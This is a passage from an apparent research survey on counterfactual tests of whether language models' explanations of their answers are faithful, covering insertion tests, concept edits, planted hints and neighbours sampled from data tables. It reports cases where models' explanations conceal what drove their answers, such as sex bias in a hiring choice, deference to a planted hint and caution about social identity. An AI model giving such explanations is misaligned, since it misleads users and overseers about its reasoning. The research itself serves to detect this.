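*FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) keeps only edits that change a classifier's label, though it does this to produce better edits rather than to test explanations. The method finds the words that matter most to the prediction of BERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, and prompts a larger model to edit the text using those words as a guide. BERT then classifies the text before and after the edit. The method drops the pair if the label stays the same, and uses the remaining pairs as worked examples in the prompt for further edits.

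The check applies to BERT's labels, so it doesn't guarantee that another model's label will change. When Qwen2.5-72B edited news articles using these examples, its own label for the article's topic changed in 39% to 77% of cases, depending on how the method picked the important words. Without the examples, the range was 17% to 25%.

A label-flip rule, which keeps only counterfactuals that change the model's answer, would badly distort the score for yes/no explanations. The BLT explanation implies that the answer to other questions about pork in Casablanca will stay "yes". If GPT-4 does answer "yes", the label hasn't changed and the filter discards the question. If GPT-4 answers "no", as it did for pork belly, the question stays and counts as a wrong prediction. Precision is therefore zero, however often the explanation was right. If an explanation instead implies that the answer will change,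 all its surviving predictions are correct. The rule therefore gives higher scores to narrow explanations that tie the answer to a detail and imply that altering it would reverse the answer. The distortion is milder with more than two labels, because knowing that the label changed doesn't reveal the new one.

Mayne and colleagues instead keep inputs close to the original. Their inputs are mostly short descriptions of similar people, such as patients or employees. Staying close limits how much outside knowledge the simulator needs, and in their experiments explanations helped less as the distance grew. But an explanation that fits only one patient and a few similar ones can do as well as one that states a general rule, because no distant inputs are tested. Close inputs can also be irrelevant to the explanation, as when two patients differ only in cholesterol but the explanation discusses only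 age.

Mayne and colleagues keep such cases and measure simulatability gain instead of precision. This removes the advantage that vague explanations have under an entailment filter. If a model says it chose the more helpful reply, a simulator can predict its choice whenever one reply is obviously better. Those predictions raise precision but add nothing to the gain, because the simulator would have made them without the explanation.

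Incomplete explanations can also score lower. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention race or marital status when explaining its prediction of a person's income, but it changed the prediction when those attributes changed. A generator that bases counterfactuals on the explanation would probably have missed this one. Selecting counterfactuals by distance can include it because the selection doesn't depend on what the explanation mentions.

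Scoring without a filter penalizes explanations that are accurate but narrow, as well as honest statements of uncertainty. GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing "arbitrarily" in a dilemma where five people die either way. An entailment filter would discard most counterfactuals for this explanation, because it implies no particular answer. Without a filter, the simulator has to pick an answer and may be wrong half the time, even if the explanation is true. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish whether the explanation is true. They suggest sampling the model's answer repeatedly and comparing how often it gives each one.

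The measured gain also depends on how abstentions are scored. Hong and Roth count them as wrong when they compute a language model judge's overall accuracy. For GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and the questions GPT-4 wrote, this accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. But when the judge did make a prediction, its accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%, so about 13 of the 15 points came from making predictions more often. If abstentions count as coin flips, the gain halves to about 7 points. Hong and Roth's human participants had to answer every question, and their accuracy over all seven types of counterfactual rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

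Other filters keep counterfactuals according to how models actually respond to them, which requires running the models before deciding what counts.

### One set for all explanations, or one for each?

If each explanation is tested on a separate set of counterfactuals, the scores aren't directly comparable, because the narrower explanation may get an easier set. A shared set avoids this. Mayne and colleagues used the same 7,000 pairs of original and counterfactual inputs for 18 models. This also let them replace a model's explanation with one that another model had written for the same answer, and see which helped more. With separate sets, the questions would have changed along with the explanation.

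On the same inputs, one model's answers can be harder to predict than another's. Without explanations, simulators correctly predicted Gemma 3 1B's answers 63.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash's 74.6% of the time on a shared set of inputs, so each model still needs its own baseline. Two explanations of the same model's answer are easier to compare, because the inputs, answers and baseline are all the same.

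Filtering can undo the benefit of using a shared set of questions. If annotators apply the entailment rule to each explanation separately, they may keep five of the shared questions for A and nine for B, so the two explanations are again scored on different questions. Keeping only the questions that are simulatable for both would fix this, but it would remove the questions that B covers and A doesn't. Keeping every question that is simulatable for at least one of them gives B credit for its breadth, as long as the simulator has to guess when A doesn't imply an answer.

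A pooled set would combine some advantages of both designs. A generator would write questions from each explanation, and every explanation would be tested on all of them. If a second explanation for rejecting the software engineer cited her sex, the generator would write a question about a man with the same skills. That question would also test the explanation that cites only her limited proficiency. Pooling can expose such an omission only if at least one explanation mentions the missing factor.

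## What do hand edits, word insertions and concept edits test?

A generator that isn't given the explanation can vary a factor that the explanation leaves out, such as the software engineer's sex. Polyjuice is one such generator, but there are more deliberate methods. A person can rewrite the input, a program can insert a word, or a language model can change one fact at a time. Researchers developed most of these methods for purposes other than prediction tests, so the methods need some adapting.

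### Edits by hand

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested whether models had mastered the tasks in ten datasets or only found shortcuts. They wrote contrast sets, which are groups of slightly altered copies of a test item, usually with a different correct answer. One item has a sentence describing two chow dogs face to face in a photograph. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes the sentence false.

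The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and had usually created them. They listed the skills each dataset should test, then made small edits that called on those skills. They worked without seeing a model's answers, which would have steered them towards that model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits took 17 to 50 hours. At that rate, the 7,000 pairs in Mayne and colleagues' test would take 117 to 350 hours.

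In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic".

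Workers earned $0.65 per review and spent about five minutes on each. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%. They also had workers edit pairs of sentences to change the logical relation between them, and paid other workers $0.15 to check each pair. Payments totaled $10,778.14.

For that money, an experimenter gets sensible inputs, each with a known correct answer. A careful editor also updates the rest of the text to match a change, such as the rating in a review whose verdict has changed. Gardner and colleagues thought this would be hard to automate, because reliably changing the correct answer usually requires a model that can already do the task. Current language models can do most of these tasks, so the objection is now much weaker.

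Hand edits can expose an explanation that cites good reasons when the model's answer in fact depends on something improper. Suppose a model judges a review of a horror film to be negative and explains that the reviewer found the plot dull. If the model relies on the genre instead, it will probably still answer "negative" after an editor changes the review to call the plot gripping, and a simulator who trusted the explanation will be wrong. Such shortcuts do occur. One small classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained was 79.3% accurate on the original reviews but only 55.7% accurate on the revised ones. A failure like this shows that the model relies on something the editor didn't change, but it doesn't show what that is.

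Most of these edits reverse the correct answer, so a prediction test would also need some that leave it unchanged. On movie reviews, BERT classified both the original and the edited version correctly in 77.8% of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, so someone who always predicted that BERT's answer would reverse would be right at least that often.

A single edit is also only one of many possible edits. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so an explanation might correctly predict the model's verdict on one version but not the other. Workers often changed several things in a review at once. This can reveal combinations of features that matter together, but if the verdict changes, nobody can tell which change caused it.

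### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) automated the editing and limited it to inserting words. They trained versions of T5, a small language model, to give an answer and an explanation. In one example, the model judges how "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument. It answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the editor inserts "blue" before "suit", the model switches to "contradiction" and gives the explanation "A man is not a tall person."

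Inserting "blue" changed the answer, so by their rule at least one inserted word must appear in the explanation of the new answer. This explanation doesn't mention "blue", so it counts as unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents why the model gave its answer.

Atanasova and colleagues used two editors. The random editor inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The learned editor was another T5 model, which they trained to restore one to three consecutive hidden words in a text, given the explained model's answer. To produce a counterfactual, they gave it a different answer and had it generate words to match. Each editor tried four candidates at each of four positions.

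For up to 59.04% of the inputs, the editors together produced an insertion that changed the answer but was not mentioned in the explanation. The highest rate was on a set of commonsense questions, where insertions changed the answer for 67.45% of the inputs and the explanation left out the insertion in 87.54% of those cases.

The editors had up to 32 attempts at each input, and one unmentioned insertion was enough for the input to count toward the 59%. More attempts would probably have raised the figure. It therefore doesn't show that 59% of the model's explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it as an overall estimate. They also acknowledge that an insertion may change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, but they expect such cases to be rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion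 anyway.

### Checking for a mention and checking a prediction

The insertion test checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so it has no simulator. A prediction test depends instead on what a reader can infer from the explanation. Hase and Potts, for example, tell their simulator to consider how the model seems to understand the topic and not to simply predict the correct answer, because the model makes mistakes.

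An explanation can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the model rejects the software engineer and explains, "This woman has limited proficiency in Python." The explanation mentions her sex, but nobody would infer from it that a man with the same skills would get the job. Suppose instead the model explains that it rejects anyone with less than five years' experience. A simulator can correctly predict that inserting "enthusiastic" into her application will make no difference. The insertion test leaves out this correct prediction because it counts only insertions that change the answer.

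The two checks also examine different explanations. A simulator reads the explanation the model gave for the original input, while the insertion test examines the explanation it gives after the edit. A mention of "blue" in the second explanation doesn't show that the first would have helped a reader predict the change in the model's answer.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found that a model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating its entire input as the explanation. They also objected to treating a change of answer as all or nothing, because an insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% then counts as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

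They therefore measured how far each insertion moved the model's probabilities:

impact = ½ × sum over all answers of |probability after − probability before|

With two possible answers, the first insertion has an impact of 0.02 and the second 0.48. Siegel and colleagues then calculated the correlation between an insertion's impact and whether the explanation mentioned it. Mentioning a high-impact insertion raises the correlation, and so does leaving out a low-impact one, so repeating the whole input in the explanation no longer helps. In one example, a sentence describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model judges the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" has an impact of 0.7, and the model explains that "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

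The results for post-hoc explanations by the largest model they tested, Llama 2 70B, show how much this matters:

| Task | Answer-changing insertions left unmentioned | Correlation between impact and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the sentence that violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

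The explanations for the multiple-choice questions are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention unimportant insertions almost as often as important ones. The correlation between an insertion's importance and whether the explanation mentions it is therefore close to zero, even though these explanations score best of the three on the original measure.

The correlation still depends on whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so an illogical explanation that contains the right words scores well. A synonym doesn't count as a mention. Siegel and colleagues also needed the model's answer probabilities, which an experimenter can't always obtain.

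The simpler insertion test has stayed in use. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had a GPT model write 20 insertions for each input, which should make them more sensible than random words. They then tried to improve the explanations of four small open models. The most successful version used the model's attention weights to pick the five input words that seemed to matter most to its answer, then had the model revise its explanation using those words as feedback. The share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations failed to mention fell from 54.81% to 36.02%. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also applied the insertion test to a method for generating explanations.

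Wang and Atanasova looked for the exact inserted word in the explanation, and a model given a list of important words is likely to include them there. So some of the improvement may come from naming more words rather than from describing their influence better. To check this, a simulator could predict the model's answers from the explanations before and after revision.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object more generally that tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because the tests don't examine the processes inside the model. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. This matters less for a prediction test, where an explanation only needs to reliably help a reader anticipate the model's answers.

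Word insertions are good at catching explanations that omit something new in the input, but poor at testing whether facts already there affect the answer, since adding an adjective doesn't remove the engineer's sex from the text or give her better skills. Inserting one word also can't show that two changes matter only in combination.

### Changing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of facts already in the input by editing whole concepts, such as a person's age or a patient's symptoms. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

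Their method starts with a language model, GPT-4o, which lists the concepts in a question and their current values. It then rewrites the question once for each concept, either replacing the value or removing the information. The explained model answers the original and each edited version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the change in how often the model gives each answer:

effect = average, over the edits to a concept, of KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before)

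The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of answer frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size across questions.

GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations imply that a concept influenced the answer. It is instructed not to count mere mentions, so this check is stricter than a word search. The final score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them as influences.

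In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question is who is "generally incompetent", and the models almost always answer that they can't tell.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
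| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the editor removed references to the men's wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues infer that the models had declined to answer partly because the question mentioned social identity, probably due to safety training, and that their explanations concealed this. GPT-3.5 was also more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when the question described him as rich.

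Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that this order could easily be wrong. The scores also don't show which influences the explanations concealed, more often social bias for GPT-3.5 and caution for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, all three models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one question, a patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but its explanations never cited it. They always cited the patient's vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

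Concept edits are therefore good for finding omissions that a generator guided by the explanation would miss. They are less useful for checking whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. If a candidate's age affected the decision, an explanation that it helped her gets the same credit as an explanation that it hurt her, because the score records only that age mattered. A prediction test using the same edits would catch the error, because a simulator would make opposite predictions from the two explanations.

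Editing one concept at a time also misses interactions. Suppose a model classifies a patient as high-risk if either her blood pressure or her cholesterol is high. If both are high, lowering only one doesn't change the classification, so neither appears to have an effect, and an explanation that correctly cites them looks unfaithful. Lowering both would change the classification, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of concepts. A question with nine concepts, like one of the medical questions, has nine single removals and 36 removals of pairs, and covering every combination takes 511 removals in total.

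### Edits that produce impossible inputs

Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each dataset and found errors in 6% of the social questions and 10% of the medical ones. In one case GPT-4o removed an ultrasound finding of a mass but left in the question about where "this adnexal mass" came from. In another it removed the word "man" but left "he" and "his", so the patient's sex was still obvious.

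Even a well-made edit may fail to remove the information it deletes. One medical question describes a young woman who is "noted to be anorexic", says she is fat and refuses meals. Deleting the diagnosis had little effect on any model's answers, possibly because the models could infer it from the rest of the question. Their explanations always cited the eating disorder, which made them look unfaithful, but the edit may have been the problem. Replacing a detail with a different one is less prone to this problem than deleting it, because the new detail overrides what the model would otherwise infer.

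Replacement, however, can produce impossible or unlikely inputs when facts depend on one another. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to short descriptions of people, the editor changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but left the detail that she had gone through menopause at or after 40. Another edit promoted an employee to an executive position but left his salary under $3,000 a month, a combination that doesn't occur in the original data. A third edit, to a dilemma about a self-driving car, made pedestrians die inside the car and passengers die on the crossing.

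These mistakes come partly from the method, which requires the editor to change one concept and keep the rest fixed. No sensible description of the breast cancer patient can satisfy that rule. A model given the edited description might treat the patient as younger, ignore the age as a typing error or give more weight to the menopause. Its explanation for the original patient didn't need to cover these possibilities, so a wrong prediction from that explanation is weak evidence against it.

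To repair the method, Mayne and colleagues had a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, carry out every step and told it to make sure that every counterfactual was possible. They produced 2,013 pairs of questions from the dataset that contains the bake sale question and used them in a prediction test. The explanations removed 9.4% of the simulators' errors for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main datasets. The subject matter may partly explain these small reductions, since explanations also helped little on the self-driving car dilemmas. The impossible examples came from other datasets, so this demonstration doesn't show how many impossible counterfactuals the new instruction prevents.

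Changing other details to keep an edited input consistent makes it harder to isolate causes. To make the breast cancer patient younger, the editor also has to change her menopausal status, so a new answer could be due to either change. This is acceptable in a prediction test because the simulator only has to predict the answer, not which change produced it.

### Planted hints

Experimenters can avoid the editing problems by adding text whose meaning they fully control. In an illustration from Parcalabescu and Frank, a model is asked whether 3!, which means 1 × 2 × 3, equals 3 or 6. It works out the product and answers 6. When the prompt adds that the suggested answer is 3, the model reasons that "3! = 3" and answers 3, without mentioning the suggestion.

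The two counterfactual prompts differ only in the hint, so if the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint is almost certainly the cause, apart from random variation between runs. The experimenter usually then checks whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. The same prompts could also test whether the explanation helps a simulator predict the model's answers. A simulator that reads "3! = 3" in the explanation predicts that the model will still answer 3 without the hint, but the model answers 6.

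Removing a hint is a fairer prediction test than adding one, because the explanation of a hinted answer could have mentioned the hint. An explanation can't mention a hint that was not yet in the prompt, and few readers would expect it to list every suggestion that might have changed the answer.

Hints can show that a model conceals a particular influence, such as deference to the user, but they don't test how it weighs the facts of a case or how those facts interact. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the model may not recognize that the hint influenced it. In that case, the explanation would still mislead a reader, but there would be no reason to suspect the model of hiding anything.

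The larger problem is that newer models follow hints less and less often. When a hint doesn't change the answer, we can't tell whether the model would have reported its influence. Suppose a model follows the hint on 400 of 1,000 questions and reports this in half of those cases. The margin of error on that rate is about 5 percentage points either way. If a later model follows the hint on only 20 questions, the margin grows to about 22 points. Those 20 are also likely to be unusual questions, perhaps ones where the model had low confidence in its original answer.

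A prediction test fails in a similar way, because an explanation can't improve predictions of an answer that never changes. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They instead vary facts that should affect the answer, such as a patient's blood pressure. Better models may learn to ignore suggested answers, but they still have to take these facts into account.

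## Can counterfactuals be taken from real data?

Tables of patients, employees and bank customers already contain many records that differ in only a few details. An experimenter can search the table for another patient who resembles the breast cancer patient, instead of editing her age, which might not fit the rest of her description. The generator is then a sampling rule, and the only text anyone has to write is the template that turns a record into sentences.

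### Finding neighbors in a table

Mayne and colleagues applied such a rule to six tables with between 8 and 13 features per record. They measured how far apart two records are by Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which they differ:

d(x, x′) = number of features i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

The rule works as follows:

1. Sort numerical values into bins. In the heart disease data, for example, one bin holds all patients under 40 and another holds those between 40 and 50.
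2. Delete duplicates, because binning can make different records identical.
3. For each record, find all the others at a distance of at most 2.
4. Skip the record if it has fewer than ten of these neighbors.
5. Build a set of ten around it by alternately adding neighbors with the same true label and neighbors with the opposite one, choosing at random each time.
6. Skip the record if the labels in the finished set are still too unbalanced.
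7. Turn the records into text with a template.

Without bins, two people of almost the same age and income would count as different on both features. Even with bins, Hamming distance counts every difference equally. In one pair from the bank data, the customer's job changes from unemployed to manager and the last sales call goes from 2–3 minutes to 5–10, which gives a distance of 2. In one breast cancer pair, only the tumor's quadrant within the same breast changes, which gives a distance of 1. The distances are close, although the change to the bank customer matters far more to the question being asked.

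The balancing step is there because in many tables one answer is much more common than the others. In the bank data, the question is whether a customer signed up for a savings product, and 90% did not. If the explained model answered "no" about as often, a simulator could score about 90% by always predicting "no".

However, the balanced labels record what happened to these people rather than the explained model's answers. Every model can therefore be tested on the same pairs, but the balance doesn't determine the flip rate. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, gave the same answer to almost every input, so its flip rate must have been low however well the labels were balanced.

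### One pair of employees

One record in the employee data describes a married woman aged 31 to 40 with a bachelor's degree and an entry-level sales job. She earns less than $3,000 a month and has been with the company for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 called her short tenure the strongest risk, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasized that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education.

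Her neighbor in the table has a postgraduate degree and has worked there for three to five years, but is otherwise identical. GPT-5.2's explanation suggests its answer will change, because the tenure is longer. Sonnet 4.5's suggests its answer will stay the same, because the job is now even further below the employee's qualifications. Both models answered as their explanations suggested.

All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation. When the two explanations were swapped, all five got both answers wrong. Mayne and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often explanations work this well. The example does show that the score doesn't depend on whether either woman really left. The true outcome matters only for balancing the set.

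### Does sampling fix the faults of written edits?

Mayne and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding written edits. Many edits change too little, some are irrelevant or incoherent, and those that stray too far from the original input end up testing outside knowledge.

Sampling allows larger changes. In one heart disease pair, the patient's cholesterol goes from normal to borderline high and his blood pressure from normal to high. Such a pair can reveal a combined effect that single edits miss. But a limit of two changed features still excludes any effect that requires changing three, and the experimenter gets only the combinations that are in the table.

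The best argument for sampling counterfactuals from real data is that they are coherent. If a real patient had a certain combination of features, the combination is possible, and no editor has to check it. This argument doesn't cover the whole study, because the employee data are synthetic and a program generated the self-driving car dilemmas. The lack of low-paid executives in the employee data is therefore weak evidence that the low-paid executive created by editing was impossible. An executive at a struggling start-up might well earn very little.

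Sampling from real data does much less to prevent irrelevant counterfactuals. In the pair where the tumor changes quadrant, the explanation mentions the lymph nodes, the tumor's size and grade, and the lack of radiation therapy, but not the quadrant. A simulator will probably predict the same answer as before, so the pair is informative mainly in the unlikely event that the model's answer changes.

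Even when two inputs are close, a simulator may still need outside knowledge. In one diabetes pair, the original patient is obese, with prediabetic glucose, high insulin and a high genetic risk. The explained model answers that she doesn't have diabetes yet, because her pancreas is producing extra insulin to keep her glucose partly under control, and adds that her genes make diabetes more likely later. The neighbor's low genetic risk supports the same answer, but her low insulin could mean that her pancreas is failing, which supports the opposite one. A simulator needs some medical knowledge to notice this conflict, and can't tell from the explanation how the model would resolve it.

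### Why the dilemmas needed another rule

The seventh dataset is based on the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Each scenario consists of two character lists of any length rather than fixed columns, so there is no natural way to count the features on which two scenarios differ. The scenarios also have no correct answers, so there are no true labels to balance.

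Mayne and colleagues generated 15,000 scenarios and grouped those with the same types of characters and the same circumstances, such as whether one group is inside the car. Two scenarios form a pair if they differ only in how many characters of each type they contain. In one pair, the second scenario adds a girl to one group and a boy to the other. The explanation for the original scenario was that equal numbers would die and that the car should avoid a risky swerve. The numbers are still equal after the change, so the explanation implies the same choice.

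This rule keeps the scenarios similar, but it is closer to a program for writing counterfactuals than to sampling from real data.

### What the main study found

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets. Each model gave its explanation either before or after its answer, at random. Five models acted as simulators. They saw the original description and the explained model's answer to it even when they weren't shown the explanation.

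| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for every model, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Small open models had both the lowest and highest scores. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, stronger models did not reliably do better.

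Some of the gain came from fewer false predictions of change. When the explained model kept its original answer, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it, depending on the simulator. Simulators seem biased toward predicting that a changed detail will change the answer, perhaps because the experimenter has put two nearly identical cases side by side. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever changed its answer, so always predicting its original answer would probably have beaten the simulators' 65.7%.

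An explanation could reduce such errors just by making the original answer sound well supported, without revealing how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues tested this by giving simulators an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the top three models in each family, NSG averaged between 30% and 36% with their own explanations and between 28% and 33% with the other model's. The advantage of a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points and was statistically significant in all five families, so self-explanations do contain something specific to the model. But another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Models that give the same answer may often have similar reasons, so this doesn't make the benefit spurious.

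The averages also hide some bad failures. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside. Its explanation was that swerving would mean actively steering into four women on the crossing. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. For ten of the models, all five simulators were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count includes any cases where the simulators would also have been wrong without the explanation.

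### Newer models and other tasks

Mayne and colleagues ran the proprietary models in January 2026, so their results predate the strongest models now in use. Researchers have since applied similar tests to newer models, but without sampling records from tables.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses NSG to evaluate a method for making a model's answers fit its explanations. The method removes every concept that the explanation didn't cite, then asks the model again. Before the removal, NSG for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B was −8.3% and −19.0%, respectively, on questions with a planted hint, and 0.6% and 10.2% on questions about social stereotypes.

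These scores are far below those from the tables, but they don't show that newer models explain themselves worse. For the hint test, Luo and colleagues chose questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, and explanations are most likely to mislead in those cases. For the stereotype questions, they made the counterfactuals by editing concepts.

A result from Karvonen and colleagues is harder to dismiss because they tested explanations from one of the same models. Qwen3-8B's explanations did not help any of five simulators on variants of open-ended prompts, whereas its NSG was 29.2% on the tables and dilemmas. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger and newer model, did no better. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain this. Unlike an open-ended prompt, a task such as judging a patient can give the model a list of a dozen features. The model's explanation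 can cover most of them, and the counterfactual will change one or two.

### Another question about the same passage

Text without columns can still come in groups. For the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, crowdworkers wrote several questions about each Wikipedia passage. Some are trick questions that the passage doesn't answer. Hong and Roth drew one question at random as the original and another about the same passage as the counterfactual, which gave them 1,204 pairs.

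This rule is much looser than a limit of two features. In one pair, the original question is "What did the Islamic State proclaim itself in 2015?", which is a trick question because the passage dates the proclamation of a caliphate to 2014. The counterfactual asks what type of group the Islamic State is. An explanation of the first answer might show how carefully the model checks dates, but that is little help in predicting how it will describe the group, compared with knowing what the passage says.

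The explanations may well have supplied information from the passage that the simulator lacked. Hong and Roth's formal description of the test includes the passage in the simulator's input, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and, in one condition, the explanation. One of their examples suggests that the simulator did work without the passage. The counterfactual asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the explanation, the simulator guessed 1890, which it would have had little reason to do if it had seen the passage. Given the explanation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

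If explanations help mainly by passing on the contents of the passage, another model's reasoning should help almost as much, and it did. Llama 3 8B's own chain-of-thought raised the share of its answers that the simulator predicted exactly by 24.0 percentage points, compared with 22.8 points for reasoning from Qwen2.5 7B and 19.0 for reasoning from Mistral 7B. Even a random sentence from the passage, presented as the one Llama had relied on, added about 4.5 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model. The test therefore measures something useful to a reader who doesn't have the passage, but it provides little evidence of how the model decides.

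Giving the simulator the passage in both conditions would remove this advantage, but a capable simulator might then answer the question itself and ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when language models simulated small text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. On movie reviews, the simulators still gave the correct answer almost every time, with or without explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the explained model is wrong, because predicting the model differs from doing the task only in those cases.

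The tables are less vulnerable to this shortcut. On the six tables with true labels, the explained models' average accuracy ranged from 39% to 67%, so a simulator that knew every correct answer would still often fail to predict the models' answers.

Requests to a chatbot can also be grouped by subject. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) sorted an existing collection of requests into ten categories, such as attempts to elicit hate speech. They asked a model to describe how it handles each category and compared the description with its responses to individual requests. After they trained the model to make its descriptions match its behavior, another model using those descriptions predicted refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Each description is a general rule, so any request in the category is relevant to it. Sampling from a category would work less well for testing an explanation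 of a single answer, because two requests for hateful content may have little else in common.

### What the tables leave out

All the tasks in the main study have two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues consider extending NSG to free text an open problem. Sampling counterfactuals from real data adds another difficulty, because it is hard to find two emails or legal questions that differ in only one or two respects.

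A table also contains only the features its makers chose to record. The income data come from the 1994 US census and include race, sex and marital status, so a pair can show that a model relies on one of these features that its explanation leaves out. But if a hiring model is influenced by applicants' names and the table has no column for names, no sampled pair will show this. In an online summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call for tests on many medical or legal datasets. This would cover more features, though each dataset would still have fixed columns.

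The rule is most likely to exclude unusual people. A patient with a rare combination of symptoms may have fewer than ten neighbors, so the rule skips her. It also skips people whose neighbors nearly all had the same outcome. The remaining records describe fairly typical people whose neighbors had mixed outcomes, but a doctor may most need an explanation for an unusual patient. An editor could write a counterfactual for such a patient, but it might be incoherent.

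Finally, the models may have seen these datasets in training. In one explanation, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that a diabetes question "clearly mimics" the Pima dataset, which was its source. A model that has memorized a patient's outcome, or how a feature relates to diabetes in that dataset, may answer from memory and then explain the answer in medical terms. Mayne and colleagues used three language models to search more than 145,000 explanations for signs that a model had recognized the scenario as artificial. The search found six clear cases, four of which involved Gemini 3 Pro and the Pima data.

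That search could find only models that mentioned their suspicions. Binning and rewriting the records should make individual patients harder to recognize. Gemini 3 Pro got only 67.4% of the diabetes questions right, so it can't have recalled all the outcomes. Unpublished records would be a safer source, but then other researchers could not check the results.

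## Can counterfactuals be found by experiment, or supplied by the model itself?

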